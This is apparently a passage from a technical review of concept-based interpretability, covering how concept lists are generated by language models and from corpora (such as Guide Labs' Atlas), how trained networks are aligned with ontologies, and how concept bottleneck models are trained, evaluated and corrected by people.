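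Later work has kept most of this method. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses the three requests with GPT-3. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o to write concepts for chest X-rays and filters them with a version of CLIP trained on medical images. This addresses a weakness of the original method, which Oikarinen and colleagues did not recommend for medical data if labelled concepts were available. In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), GPT-4 also groups the classes into broader categories and writes a separate list of concepts for each level. This is an easy way to get some relations, but they hold between the classes, not between the concepts on the lists.

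Repeating the same requests gives a different list. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated their ImageNet concepts, they got 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523. Accuracy fell only from 71.95% to 71.89%, but the concepts and weights behind a particular decision could be quite different. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compared five lists for the same 100 classes and found that they overlapped only moderately and differed in wording and specificity. In *Concepts in Motion* (2025), accuracy varied only moderately across five lists that GPT-5 generated for classifying videos.

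Stable accuracy helps anyone who only wants a working classifier, but it is a problem for interpretability. Two networks can be equally accurate and still explain the same photograph with different concepts, so the builder can't use accuracy to determine which list is closer to how the network would naturally divide up the images, or whether any list is close.

### Deriving the list from a corpus

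A general language model has no short list of classes to ask about. Guide Labs, a company that trains language models with named concepts inside them, therefore built Atlas, a system that extracts concepts from training text. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) first described the system, and the company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) added more detail and a study with human raters.

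Guide Labs first looked for an existing library and rejected three kinds. A dictionary of 40,000 frequent words could not express ideas that take more than a word. Features from sparse autoencoders need not mean anything to people. Lists for single tasks, such as sorting news stories, were too narrow. The survey did not discuss hand-built ontologies such as WordNet or Cyc, though these would also have struggled with some of the company's five requirements:

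- The library should contain both broad themes, such as "machine learning", and narrow ones, such as "gradient clipping for recurrent networks".
- Its concepts should apply to passages within a document.
- It should cover style, such as tone and formality, as well as subject matter.
- It should be broad enough for web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing.
- People with suitable expertise should understand the concepts and want to use them when they assess a model.

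None of the five asks for relations between concepts. Atlas was meant to produce a list, and the hierarchy came later.

Guide Labs sampled 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each, because a model that tags a whole document tends to summarise it. Mistral Small 3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, then gave each chunk 10 to 15 free-form tags for its topic, purpose, tone and minor details. One passage about catching rare Pokémon got tags including "shiny-mechanics", "how-to" and "random-generation". The company chose this model because it reliably kept to the required format. Even a 1% failure rate would have made nearly half a million chunks unusable. The process produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

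A second model turned each distinct tag into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters, putting "missing pet" and "missing dog" together, for example. Mistral rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and Guide Labs dropped the 17,443 clusters that scored too low. As an example of a low-scoring cluster, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* shows "karrablast", "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar", which share little except their spelling. Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each of the 62,557 remaining clusters. Guide Labs then merged near-duplicates in two or three rounds, which left about 33,606 concepts.

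The published total is 33,732 because it includes about 126 labels that did not come from clustering. Guide Labs wrote these as fixed lists of roughly 80 tones, 38 demographic references and 8 categories relevant to AI alignment. Even the most data-driven library has a small hand-chosen part, for areas the company knew in advance it wanted to monitor.

**From concepts to a labelled corpus.** Running Mistral on the full corpus would have been expensive, so Guide Labs trained a much smaller model, with about 0.6 billion parameters in its main part, to assign the concepts. It was trained on 2.3 million chunks and then labelled about 11 billion, which contain 1.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The training data recorded only which concepts a chunk had. A missing label might mean that the concept was absent or that the labelling had missed it, so the training procedure could not assume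 that every unlabelled concept was absent.

The labels became less relevant at each step. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for relevance to the chunk was 3.62 for the original tags, 3.50 for the concepts that replaced them and 2.94 for the small model's labels on new text. A network trained on this corpus learns from the small model's labels. Guide Labs counted any rating of 2 or more as a success, although its instructions define 2 as a weak or tangential connection. The ratings came from Mistral, which had also written the tags and the names. People rated tags and concepts on samples of 50 chunks and gave scores about 0.4 points higher, which is somewhat reassuring.

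### A hand-made order for machine-made concepts

After using the data to choose the concepts, Guide Labs placed them in a tree from the Library of Congress Classification, which American librarians designed for arranging books. The concepts occupy about 2,600 of the tree's 6,517 nodes, up to nine levels deep.

Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, technology and social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%. Guide Labs says these shares reflect the corpus, not an editorial choice about which fields matter. But the company chose the corpus and balanced the sample to give mathematics, code and academic writing each a large share. A sample with more fiction or news would have produced a different library.

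The tree also organizes concepts by topic, whereas an is-a hierarchy organizes them by kind. A text about moons belongs under astronomy, but a moon is not a kind of astronomy. The links support conclusions about topics, such as that a passage about algebra is also about mathematics. They don't support the inference from "animals die" to "dogs die", because things filed under a subject heading don't inherit its properties.

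### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can give a fluent name to almost any pile of words, so Guide Labs tested whether people would recognise the concepts. The raters did not see the original passages. They saw words that were unusually common in the chunks with a given concept, ranked by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

where P(w | c) is how often word w appears in chunks with concept c, and P(w) is how often it appears in all chunks. If "orbit" appeared in 10% of the chunks about planetary moons and 0.1% of all chunks, its lift would be 100.

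In the first phase, nine people looked at the word lists for 100 concepts, named each concept and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. The mean rating was 3.52 out of 5. The raters called the list recognisable in 55% of the 303 responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. They agreed only moderately.

In the second phase, eight people rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. Atlas names averaged 3.98 and names written by other participants 3.50. Names of different concepts with similar wording averaged 2.72, and names of neighbours in the library tree 2.08. The raters gave these wrong names low scores, so they did not approve everything that sounded plausible. The advantage of the Atlas names was smaller for concepts with incoherent word lists (0.22 points) than for the others (more than 0.5), as one would expect if the names describe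 real patterns.

The study is good evidence that a language model can name such clusters at least as well as a person who sees only a list of words. The comparison was slightly uneven, because Mistral wrote its names from 50 to 100 tags per cluster, which probably give more information about a concept than loose words do. The study is much weaker evidence about the whole library, because it tested names for only about 0.1% of the concepts. The 100 concepts included ten from each of the nine largest branches, so science made up 10% of the sample but 38% of the library, and the average of 3.52 may not hold for all the concepts. Even when a name is good, the small model may apply the label to the wrong passages, or a unit trained on those labels may not represent the concept.

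### How fine and how complete

The data only partly determines how detailed a list of concepts should be. Guide Labs tried grouping tags into between 100 and 100,000 clusters. Coherence rose with the number of clusters, because smaller clusters contain more similar tags, and levelled off somewhere between 40,000 and 80,000. Merging duplicates then cut the number by almost half. The result depended on how similar two concepts had to be to count as duplicates, a threshold the company lowered from 0.95 to 0.85 over three rounds. If it had stopped after one round, the library would have had about 39,000 concepts.

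Coarser concepts lose information. In one example from Monson and colleagues, a passage about two gods competing to marry the goddess Inanna had the tag "goddess-suitors". This tag became the concept "Divine Feminine Figures", which covers the goddess but not the suitors. Finer concepts are harder to learn, since each has fewer examples and more near-synonyms to confuse it with. *Concepts in Motion* describes the same trade-off for classifiers, where very few concepts limit what the network can express and very many add noise and redundancy.

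One can also ask whether a list contains everything that a network's decisions depend on. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for this. They take one layer of a trained classifier and replace its numbers with the input's scores on the listed concepts. A small extra network converts the scores back into numbers of the kind the layer produces, and the rest of the classifier runs as usual. The completeness score is

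η = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

where A_concepts is the best accuracy obtainable from the concept scores, A_model is the original accuracy and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. Yeh and colleagues applied this to a network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy. Four discovered concepts had a completeness of 0.97. If guessing gives 50%, that corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4, or about 89%.

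The score can drop sharply when one concept is missing. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever an odd number of ten independent concepts are present, each with probability one half. Someone who knows whether nine of them are present can still only guess the answer, so nine concepts have a completeness of 0 and all ten have a completeness of 1. Judging concepts one at a time would miss this. Yeh and colleagues instead credit each concept with its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the concepts to the list. If there were only two concepts, whichever came second would raise the score from 0 to 1, so each would get a credit of one half.

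However, a complete list isn't necessarily a good one. For the film reviews, a list with the single entry "positive review" could be complete and would explain nothing. Adding directions can also make a list more complete, even if they have no meaning. If a layer has 512 numbers, an input's exact scores on 512 random directions are normally enough to recover all 512 numbers. Yeh and colleagues discard low scores, which loses some of this information, but a long list of arbitrary directions could still score well on completeness.

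A builder should therefore compare any list with a meaningless one of the same length. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) includes random phrases as a baseline for this reason. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tries to measure whether a list suits a set of images, and gives terms from Roman law as an example of an unsuitable list. In one test, a quarter of the list consisted of random words. Of the concepts picked for removal using the measure, 17.9% were random words, compared with 13.7% of those picked at random. The gain is small, and the baseline is puzzling because about 25% of a random selection from such a list should be random words.

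### When knowledge outgrows the list

A list that fits a network today may not fit what the network learns later. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, named this problem an ontological crisis. It occurs when an agent has a goal defined in terms of one model of the world and then adopts a better model in which those terms have no clear meaning. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the goal has to be translated into the new model's terms.

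De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, then applying the old goal. The translation should let each model simulate the other as accurately as possible, so that translating a state, taking an action and translating back gives nearly the same result as taking the action directly.

In the worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five cells. The best translation that de Blanc's program found matched the two ends to the old ends, the second cell to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It matched the middle cell about half to the old second cell and half to the old third. The agent's goal carries over because the right-hand ends match. But if the goal had been to stand in the second cell, standing in the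 middle cell would now half satisfy it. A unit named "second cell" would have the same problem, since its name would no longer determine whether it should be on when the agent is in the middle cell.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it was too slow for large models, but its principle is still useful for choosing a list. The translation depends on how states lead to one another, not on their names. A flat list of names has no such structure, so it can be worth recording relations between concepts for later revisions, even if the network never trains on them.

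Guide Labs has already encountered a mild form of the problem. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports that the company's model, which was trained on Atlas labels, also learned thousands of concepts that were not in the library, including British spelling and the word "you" across six languages. When the company ran Atlas on another corpus, FineWeb, it derived a separate library. Each new run divides concepts differently, so a unit from one model may have no exact counterpart in the next, even if their names are similar.

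A core ontology would at least keep the general concepts the same from one model to the next. This should work for categories such as "animal", which are unlikely to change. It would help less if new knowledge changed the general concepts themselves, as quantum physics changed the concept of atoms in de Blanc's example.

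## Describing a trained network with an ontology without changing it

An ontology can serve as a vocabulary for describing a trained network without changing its weights. Existing methods are fairly good at detecting which human concepts apply to an input, but they provide much weaker evidence about how the network reaches its output.

When a description conflicts with the ontology, the error may be in the network, the ontology, or the mapping, which is the procedure that connects patterns of numbers to concepts. Suppose that a photograph produces the readout "dog, not animal". The ontology is unlikely to be wrong in this case, but the network may fail to represent dogs as animals, or the mapping may have misidentified the pattern for "animal".

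### Mapping networks

In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021) trained three networks on simple drawings of trains. Each network learned from 25,000 images to recognise one type of train, with about 99% accuracy. The training labels gave only the type. A separate ontology defined the types through intermediate concepts. For example, a type B train is either a passenger train or a long freight train.

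The method has four steps:

1. Show the network some images labelled with a concept, such as "freight train", and record about 10,500 activations from its later layers for each image.
2. Train a small classifier, called a mapping network, to tell from these activations whether the concept applies. This took 800 images for training and 200 for validation.
3. Run a new image through the network and collect the mapping networks' answers, such as "long", "freight train" and "not a passenger train".
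4. Have a reasoning program find a set of answers and ontology statements that together imply the network's output, with nothing superfluous. In this case, the train is long and a freight train, so it is a long freight train, and therefore type B.

The researchers tried 11 concepts on each network. The mapping networks were usually best at reading concepts that could help determine whether a train was of the network's type. "Has an open-roof car" was irrelevant to all three types, and the mapping networks could not read it from any network. This suggests that the mapping networks do more than recompute any concept from whatever traces of the image remain. They also usually needed fewer labelled examples than new networks trained on the images themselves. When the researchers covered parts of the images with a grey square, the mapping networks' answers changed in ways that made sense for the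 concept in 94% of cases.

In tests on 1,000 images per network, all the justifications for an image were correct in 85.5%, 94.2% and 90.6% of cases. The ontology matched the rules used to label the images, and the networks hardly ever made mistakes, so most of the failures must come from the mapping or from the choice of concepts to read. The cause would be much harder to identify with real photographs and an imperfect ontology.

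### Why a readable concept may not be used

A justification is "correct" if its concepts are true of the picture, but it may still describe the network's computation poorly. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, a for "long" and b for "freight", and the rest of the network outputs a and ignores b. A classifier can read b perfectly, although changing b would never change the output. A more flexible classifier could also detect "exactly one of a and b is 1", which the network never computes. Some of the mapping networks have three layers, so they may do part of the work of recognising a concept themselves.

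Length is irrelevant to the definition of type C, but a mapping network could read "long train" from the type C network's activations. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to the data, in which most type C trains are long. The type C network might use length as a shortcut, or the mapping network might rely on other signs of type C that tend to go with length. The mapping network's accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, and only overwriting the activations could show whether the type C network uses the concept. The researchers accept that their justifications are plausible but not necessarily real, and compare them to the reasons people come up with after making a choice.

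### Concept induction

Unlike mapping networks, which search the trained network for a given concept, concept induction starts with a unit and searches for a concept that fits it. *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (2017) sketched how to explain a classifier's behaviour with background knowledge, and listed extending this to hidden neurons as future work. In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), Dalal, Rayan and colleagues applied concept induction to individual neurons. They added further tests in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (2026).

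Their network sorts photographs into ten scenes, such as kitchen, street and skyscraper, with 86% accuracy. The ontology is a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. People had already tagged the photographs with the objects in them, and a tag such as "door" links a photograph to the class with exactly that name. For each of the 64 units in a late layer, the researchers then:

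1. ran 1,370 photographs through the network and recorded the unit's activations;
2. took the photographs that produced at least 80% of the unit's maximum activation as positive examples, and those that produced at most 20% as negative examples;
3. had a reasoning program search the hierarchy for a class, or a combination of classes, that included the positive examples and excluded the negative ones;
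4. kept the result with the highest coverage, which is the number of positives included plus the number of negatives excluded, divided by the number of examples.

Fourteen units never activated. The other 50 got labels such as "cross_walk", all with coverage above 0.96. However, even a useless label can have high coverage if most examples are negative. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, a class that includes no photographs scores 0.99. The label "paper_towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new images found with those words activated its unit.

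Dalal and colleagues tested each label on up to 200 images from Google Images. They called a label confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the unit, and 20 labels passed. They then used images they had set aside to check whether activations were significantly higher for the label's images than for others. All of the 20 labels except "building" passed this test too.

They compared these labels with those from CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to choose from 20,000 common English words, and from GPT-4, which suggested labels based on the object tags of the positive and negative examples.

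| Source of labels | Units with a confirmed label | Distinct confirmed labels | Units that also passed the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 |

GPT-4 labelled more units successfully, but often with phrases such as "kitchen" and "street scene", which mostly repeat the scenes the network had learned to recognise. Concept induction gave more specific labels, such as "teapot, saucepan". But people may not prefer specific labels. In a separate study, 265 participants compared descriptions of how two groups of photographs differed, and chose GPT-4's over concept induction's 63% of the time. They preferred descriptions written by people to both.

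The main weakness of the confirmation test is that it ignores how often a unit activates for other things. Thirteen of the 20 units with confirmed labels also activated for more than half of the images found with other labels. The unit for "central_reservation" activated for 96% of the images with that label and 85% of the others, so its activity is very weak evidence of whether an image shows a central reservation. Combining units reduces this problem. One "skyscraper" unit activated for 99% of skyscraper images and 55% of others, whereas four units were active together for 81% of skyscraper images and 13% of others. This would be expected if the network represents concepts by patterns over several units.

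Dalal and colleagues also give error rates for the labels but misinterpret them. The "buffet" unit exceeds 20% of its maximum activation for 12.4% of images without a buffet, and they conclude that at most about 12.4% of its detections are wrong. But if 10 of 1,000 images showed a buffet, the unit would produce about 123 false alarms on the other 990. Even if it detected all ten buffets, more than 90% of its detections would be wrong.

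A label can fail because of the network itself, if the unit responds to several unrelated things. It can also fail because the hierarchy lacks the right class or nobody tagged the relevant object. The test images may also be the cause. Many of the crosswalk images that did not activate the "cross_walk" unit were computer-generated, whereas the network had learned from photographs.

### Checking relations between concepts

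Byrnes's proposal to read networks with Cyc relied on facts that connect concepts, because these can expose a bad match. *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Massidda and Bacciu, takes a step in this direction by aligning WordNet with image classifiers. It uses images in which people marked the pixels belonging to each object. WordNet classes cats and dogs as animals, so pixels marked "cat" or "dog" also count as "animal". Adding general concepts this way expanded 672 labels to 1,177 concepts.

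The researchers compared the pixels each concept covers with the pixels where a unit was active. One of their scores divides the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. If a unit is active on 100 pixels, "animal" covers 150 and they share 50, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. Since a concept may have no unit of its own, they also trained a new direction for each concept in each layer.

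They then linked directions in different layers if their concepts are similar in WordNet, and measured whether a small push along the earlier direction would increase the later one. The score is the share of cases in which it would, minus 0.5. In one network, the score from "vertebrate" to "placental" (placental mammals) was 0.368, so the influence was positive in about 87% of cases. With randomly chosen concepts, the average score was zero.

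This shows that directions for related concepts tend to reinforce each other, but it doesn't test the is-a relation, which the researchers had already built into the labels. Every "placental" pixel is also a "vertebrate" pixel, so the two directions were trained on overlapping examples and might reinforce each other for that reason alone. The comparison with random concepts doesn't rule this out, because random concepts usually overlap much less. A low score would also be hard to interpret, because the network might represent the concepts separately, WordNet might group things that look nothing alike, or one of the directions might fit its concept badly.

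Massidda and Bacciu also provide some evidence about whether a network uses the units that match a concept. They switched off 27 units that matched six clothing concepts in a scene-recognition network. Top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the correct scene was among the network's top five guesses, fell by 8 percentage points for clothing stores and 5 for dressing rooms, but barely changed for most other scenes. Switching off only the units for "jersey" lowered accuracy for clothing stores by 5 points, but this removed fewer units, so removing 27 random units would have been a better comparison.

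### Comparing confusions with a hierarchy

A network can be compared with an ontology without looking inside the network. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a network tends to confuse things it represents as similar. The method assigns the probability of each possible answer to the matching concept in a hierarchy of human concepts, then adds up the probabilities from specific concepts to general ones.

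Suppose that a network gives probabilities of 0.6 to oak, 0.2 to maple and 0.2 to willow. The uncertainty, measured as entropy, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p ≈ 1.37 bits.

One level up, all the probability belongs to "tree", so the entropy is 0 and the hierarchy accounts for all the uncertainty. If the three answers were elephant, mushroom and bicycle, which have different parents, the entropy would still be 1.37 bits one level up. The method's main score, abstraction match, is the average drop in entropy.

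Boggust and colleagues applied this to a network that sorts tiny photographs into 100 classes, which the dataset's creators had grouped into 20 broader ones. For images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, combining those classes into "people" removed 74% of the network's uncertainty. But overall, the network's mistakes did not follow the hierarchy well. The network was confident of one class or at least one broader group in nearly half of its decisions, but these decisions included only 18% of its mistakes. Half of the mistakes involved four or more unrelated concepts.

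Some of the mismatches look like faults in the network, such as confusing elephants with mushrooms, perhaps because both are grey. Others come from the hierarchy, whose creators had to split vehicles into two arbitrary groups so that every group would have exactly five classes. Confusing sharks with whales counts as a mismatch because one is a fish and the other a mammal, but the two look alike in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. That confusion is a fault only if the network is supposed to learn biology rather than appearance.

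The researchers also used the method to check a set of hospital records against ICD-9, an international classification of diseases. Medical coders noticed that the records used vague "unspecified" codes too often. The next version already had more specific codes, so the problem came partly from ICD-9 itself.

If a network is confident and correct, the method has no confusion to analyse, so its score does not show how the network relates the concept to others. Even when there is confusion, the outputs are only indirect evidence about the representation.

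### Extracting a hierarchy from a network

Another approach is to derive a hierarchy from the network first and then test the network against names from a human ontology. In *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) did this with CLIP, which represents text and images in the same space. They took CLIP's representations of ten phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and repeatedly merged the closest ones into groups. They represented each group by the average of its members and named it after the closest match among related concepts in ConceptNet.

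Merging would produce a tree from any ten lists of numbers, so getting a tree doesn't show that it is a good one. To test it, the researchers classified images by starting at the top and moving to the closest branch at each step. With the largest version of CLIP, this was 92% accurate, while comparing images directly with the ten classes was 95% accurate. A smaller version produced a stranger tree, which separated out vehicles and then "meat", and its accuracy was about 46%.

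They then tested a tree from earlier work that grouped the classes by clustering a network's representations. Only the names of the broader groups came from WordNet or GPT-4. The researchers added these names to the phrases, so that "cat" might become "animal, pet, cat". With names from WordNet, the largest model's accuracy fell to 52%. Keser and colleagues suggest that parts of the labelled tree are missing from CLIP's knowledge or inconsistent with it. But the errors were concentrated in classes with technical parents such as "non-mammalian vertebrate", a phrase that rarely appears in photo captions. The model could group the animals correctly and still fail to connect the group with that name, in which case the mapping would be at fault.

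A small experiment on a language model shows how much the mapping can matter. In *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) used a group of ontologies about academic conferences, with 174 known matches between their classes. They turned each class into a short text, ran it through Gemma 2 2B and recorded the active sparse autoencoder features. The similarity between two classes' features had a correlation of only 0.09 with whether the classes matched. When they also translated the texts into French, kept only the features active in both languages and averaged their values, the correlation rose to 0.39.

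The model and the ontologies were the same in both cases, so the poor result in English was at least partly due to the mapping. But the improvement was inconsistent. With longer descriptions, adding French raised the correlation only from 0.18 to 0.20, while adding Chinese raised it to 0.35. The features that remained were not obviously about the concepts. For the class "Author", one feature was automatically described as being about the letter "N".

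## Training units to stand for named concepts

Training a unit to represent a concept removes the need to search for that concept afterwards. The main drawback is that training requires concept labels. It can also reduce accuracy, although with the best recent image networks the drop is often two percentage points or less. Whether the rest of the network uses the unit depends on the unit's position in the network.

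### Clamping outputs and clamping a layer

During training, clamping pulls a unit's value ĉ towards a label c, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. For yes-or-no concepts, the usual penalty is the cross-entropy instead of the squared difference:

−[c ln ĉ + (1 − c) ln(1 − ĉ)]

If the concept is present, the loss is 0.11 for a value of 0.9 and 1.61 for a value of 0.2, and it is zero only for a value of 1.

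The easiest way to train a unit to stand for a named concept is to add it as an extra output. A network that identifies birds could have one output for the species and another for "red wings". The hidden layers must carry enough information to predict "red wings", but they can spread it over any units. Overwriting the "red wings" output doesn't change the species prediction, because the network doesn't use that output to predict the species.

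Clamping an intermediate layer has a stronger effect. If the later layers receive only the clamped units, the prediction has to depend on them.

### How a concept bottleneck model works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived this older idea for modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The first part of their model, g, maps an input x to k concept values, ĉ = g(x), and the second part, f, maps those values to a prediction, ŷ = f(ĉ). They convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to k units and training each unit to predict one concept. Concept labels are needed only during training.

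Training involves two losses. The concept loss L_C measures how far the concept values are from their labels, added up over the k concepts. The task loss L_Y measures how far the final prediction is from the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to combine them:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts from the input, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. When the model runs, f receives g's imperfect predictions, which it never met in training.
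- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions. This allows f to give less weight to concepts that g predicts badly.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, by minimising L_Y + λL_C.

The number λ sets the weight given to the concepts in joint training. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network with one narrow layer, and as λ becomes very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

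### Results on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. The first was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs from the CUB dataset, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The second was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in about 36,000 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The knee error below is the root mean square error, roughly the typical distance between the model's grade and the radiologists' grade.

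| Model | Bird species wrong | Knee grade error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Same network without concept labels | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network without the narrow layer | 17.3% | 0.443 |
| Ordinary network with a concept loss on the side | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the concepts nearly define it. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by over 6 points with the other schemes. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match the ordinary network, while on the bird task the bottleneck reduced the amount of data needed by little or nothing.

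A simplified analysis in the same paper suggests when to expect such savings. It assumes that every relationship is linear and that the answer depends on the input only through the concepts. With d input numbers, k concepts, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concept labels and σ_Y² in the answers, Koh and colleagues showed that with many training examples,

excess error with bottleneck / excess error without ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

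where excess error is the part that a perfect model would avoid. For 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is 0.11/1.1 = 0.1. If the concept labels are as noisy as the answers, it rises to about 0.5. A short list of cleanly labelled concepts therefore helps most.

The named units also predicted concepts more accurately than linear classifiers trained afterwards on an ordinary network's layers. On the birds, the bottlenecks got at most 3.4% of the concepts wrong, and the classifiers got 9.3% wrong.

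But the bird labels make this look better than it is. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so every crow has the same concept labels, even in photographs that hide its wings. A network that recognises crows can therefore get all of a crow's concepts right without detecting any of them. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the voted labels match the original labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. When they trained classifiers on the original labels alone, the best one identified only 37.5% of the birds. Cleaner labels could raise that figure, since a single online worker labelled each photograph and made mistakes, but it still suggests that much of a bottleneck's accuracy comes from leakage, the information a named unit carries beyond the concept it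 is named for.

### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Later models have surpassed the 2020 figures. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 86.73% accuracy on the birds, compared with 80.1% for the joint model of 2020. Ordinary networks have improved too. With the image network DINOv2, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports 84.6% with a bottleneck and 86.7% without one. The gap is larger with another network, SigLIP2, which reaches 77.8% with a bottleneck and 83.7% without one.

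Not every recent bottleneck beats the old one, and the choice of image network can matter more than the year of publication. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) reports 72.79% on the birds with human-annotated attributes and ResNet-50, an older image network. Saralajew and colleagues got 72.6% from a joint bottleneck with the smaller ResNet-18.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, one bottleneck built on ResNet-50 reached 85.5% on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same network. On scene recognition, the bottleneck reached 35.4% and the linear classifier 47.3%. With the strongest image network in the study, the ImageNet scores were much closer, at 96.1% and 96.6%. The ResNet-50 bottleneck was trained with distillation, which teaches a bottleneck to imitate the outputs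 of the unrestricted classifier. Without distillation, it reached only 82.3% on the ImageNet classes.

A model can also reach high accuracy with meaningless concepts. Many recent models, including the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues, compute the concept values as W_c h, where h is the image network's representation, and the class scores as W_f W_c h. The product of two matrices is a single matrix, so with a long enough list of concepts, such a model can match any linear classifier on h, whatever the concepts are called. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* demonstrated this by using random strings such as "yeoxs" as concepts, which gave over 85% accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes. The remedy was to put a ReLU inside the part that computes the concepts. Replacing the relevant concepts with meaningless ones then lowered accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points.

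### Correcting a concept

A bottleneck's main advantage over extra outputs is that a person can correct a concept and get a new prediction. Suppose a model has three concepts, "black wings", "red breast" and "short beak", with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. It gives species A weights of 2, −3 and 1, and species B weights of 1, 2 and 0. The scores are:

A: 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

B: 1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.3

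The model chooses A. A birdwatcher who can see that the breast is red sets the second value to 1:

A: 1.8 − 3 + 0.8 = −0.4

B: 0.9 + 2 + 0 = 2.9

The answer changes to B. The weights also show how close the original decision was, since the two scores are equal when "red breast" is 0.34.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by substituting the true labels. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. These results are optimistic because the simulation assumes experts make no mistakes.

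Independent training gave the best results when every knee concept was corrected, but slightly worse results without corrections. Its second part, f, had learned from true labels, which are what a correction supplies. In sequential or joint training, f learns from predicted values instead. If the predicted value for "red breast" never rises above 0.6 in training, even for birds with red breasts, f will treat 0.6 as a clear yes, and correcting the value to 1 may push its output too far.

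Accuracy before correction is a poor guide to how well corrections will work. When Koh and colleagues corrected the concepts in a joint knee model with a small λ of 0.01, the model got slightly worse because its units did not match the concepts well. In the joint bird model, f received raw scores with no fixed maximum, so there was no exact value for "present", and Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each unit's values in training. Passing probabilities to f instead made corrections work better but raised the error without corrections from 19.9% to 22.4%.

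Correcting a model's estimate of a concept can improve its prediction even when the concept doesn't cause the outcome. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling value could still improve the predicted grade, although reducing a patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

Removing a concept can show how much a model depends on it. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes a system that grades the severity of knee disease from named features. Removing the joint-space evidence reduced the share of the most severe cases that the system graded correctly from 88% to 0%. Loss of joint space largely defines the higher grades, so the system depends on the right feature, but an error in that feature could hide severe disease.

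### When people make the corrections

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested these models with 705 people. Participants had to tell two species of sparrow apart in one study and judge whether emails were fraudulent in the other. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them.

| Help from the model | Sparrows | Emails |
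|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 76% |
| Its answer | 79% | 81% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 82% | 83% |
| Its answer and six concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

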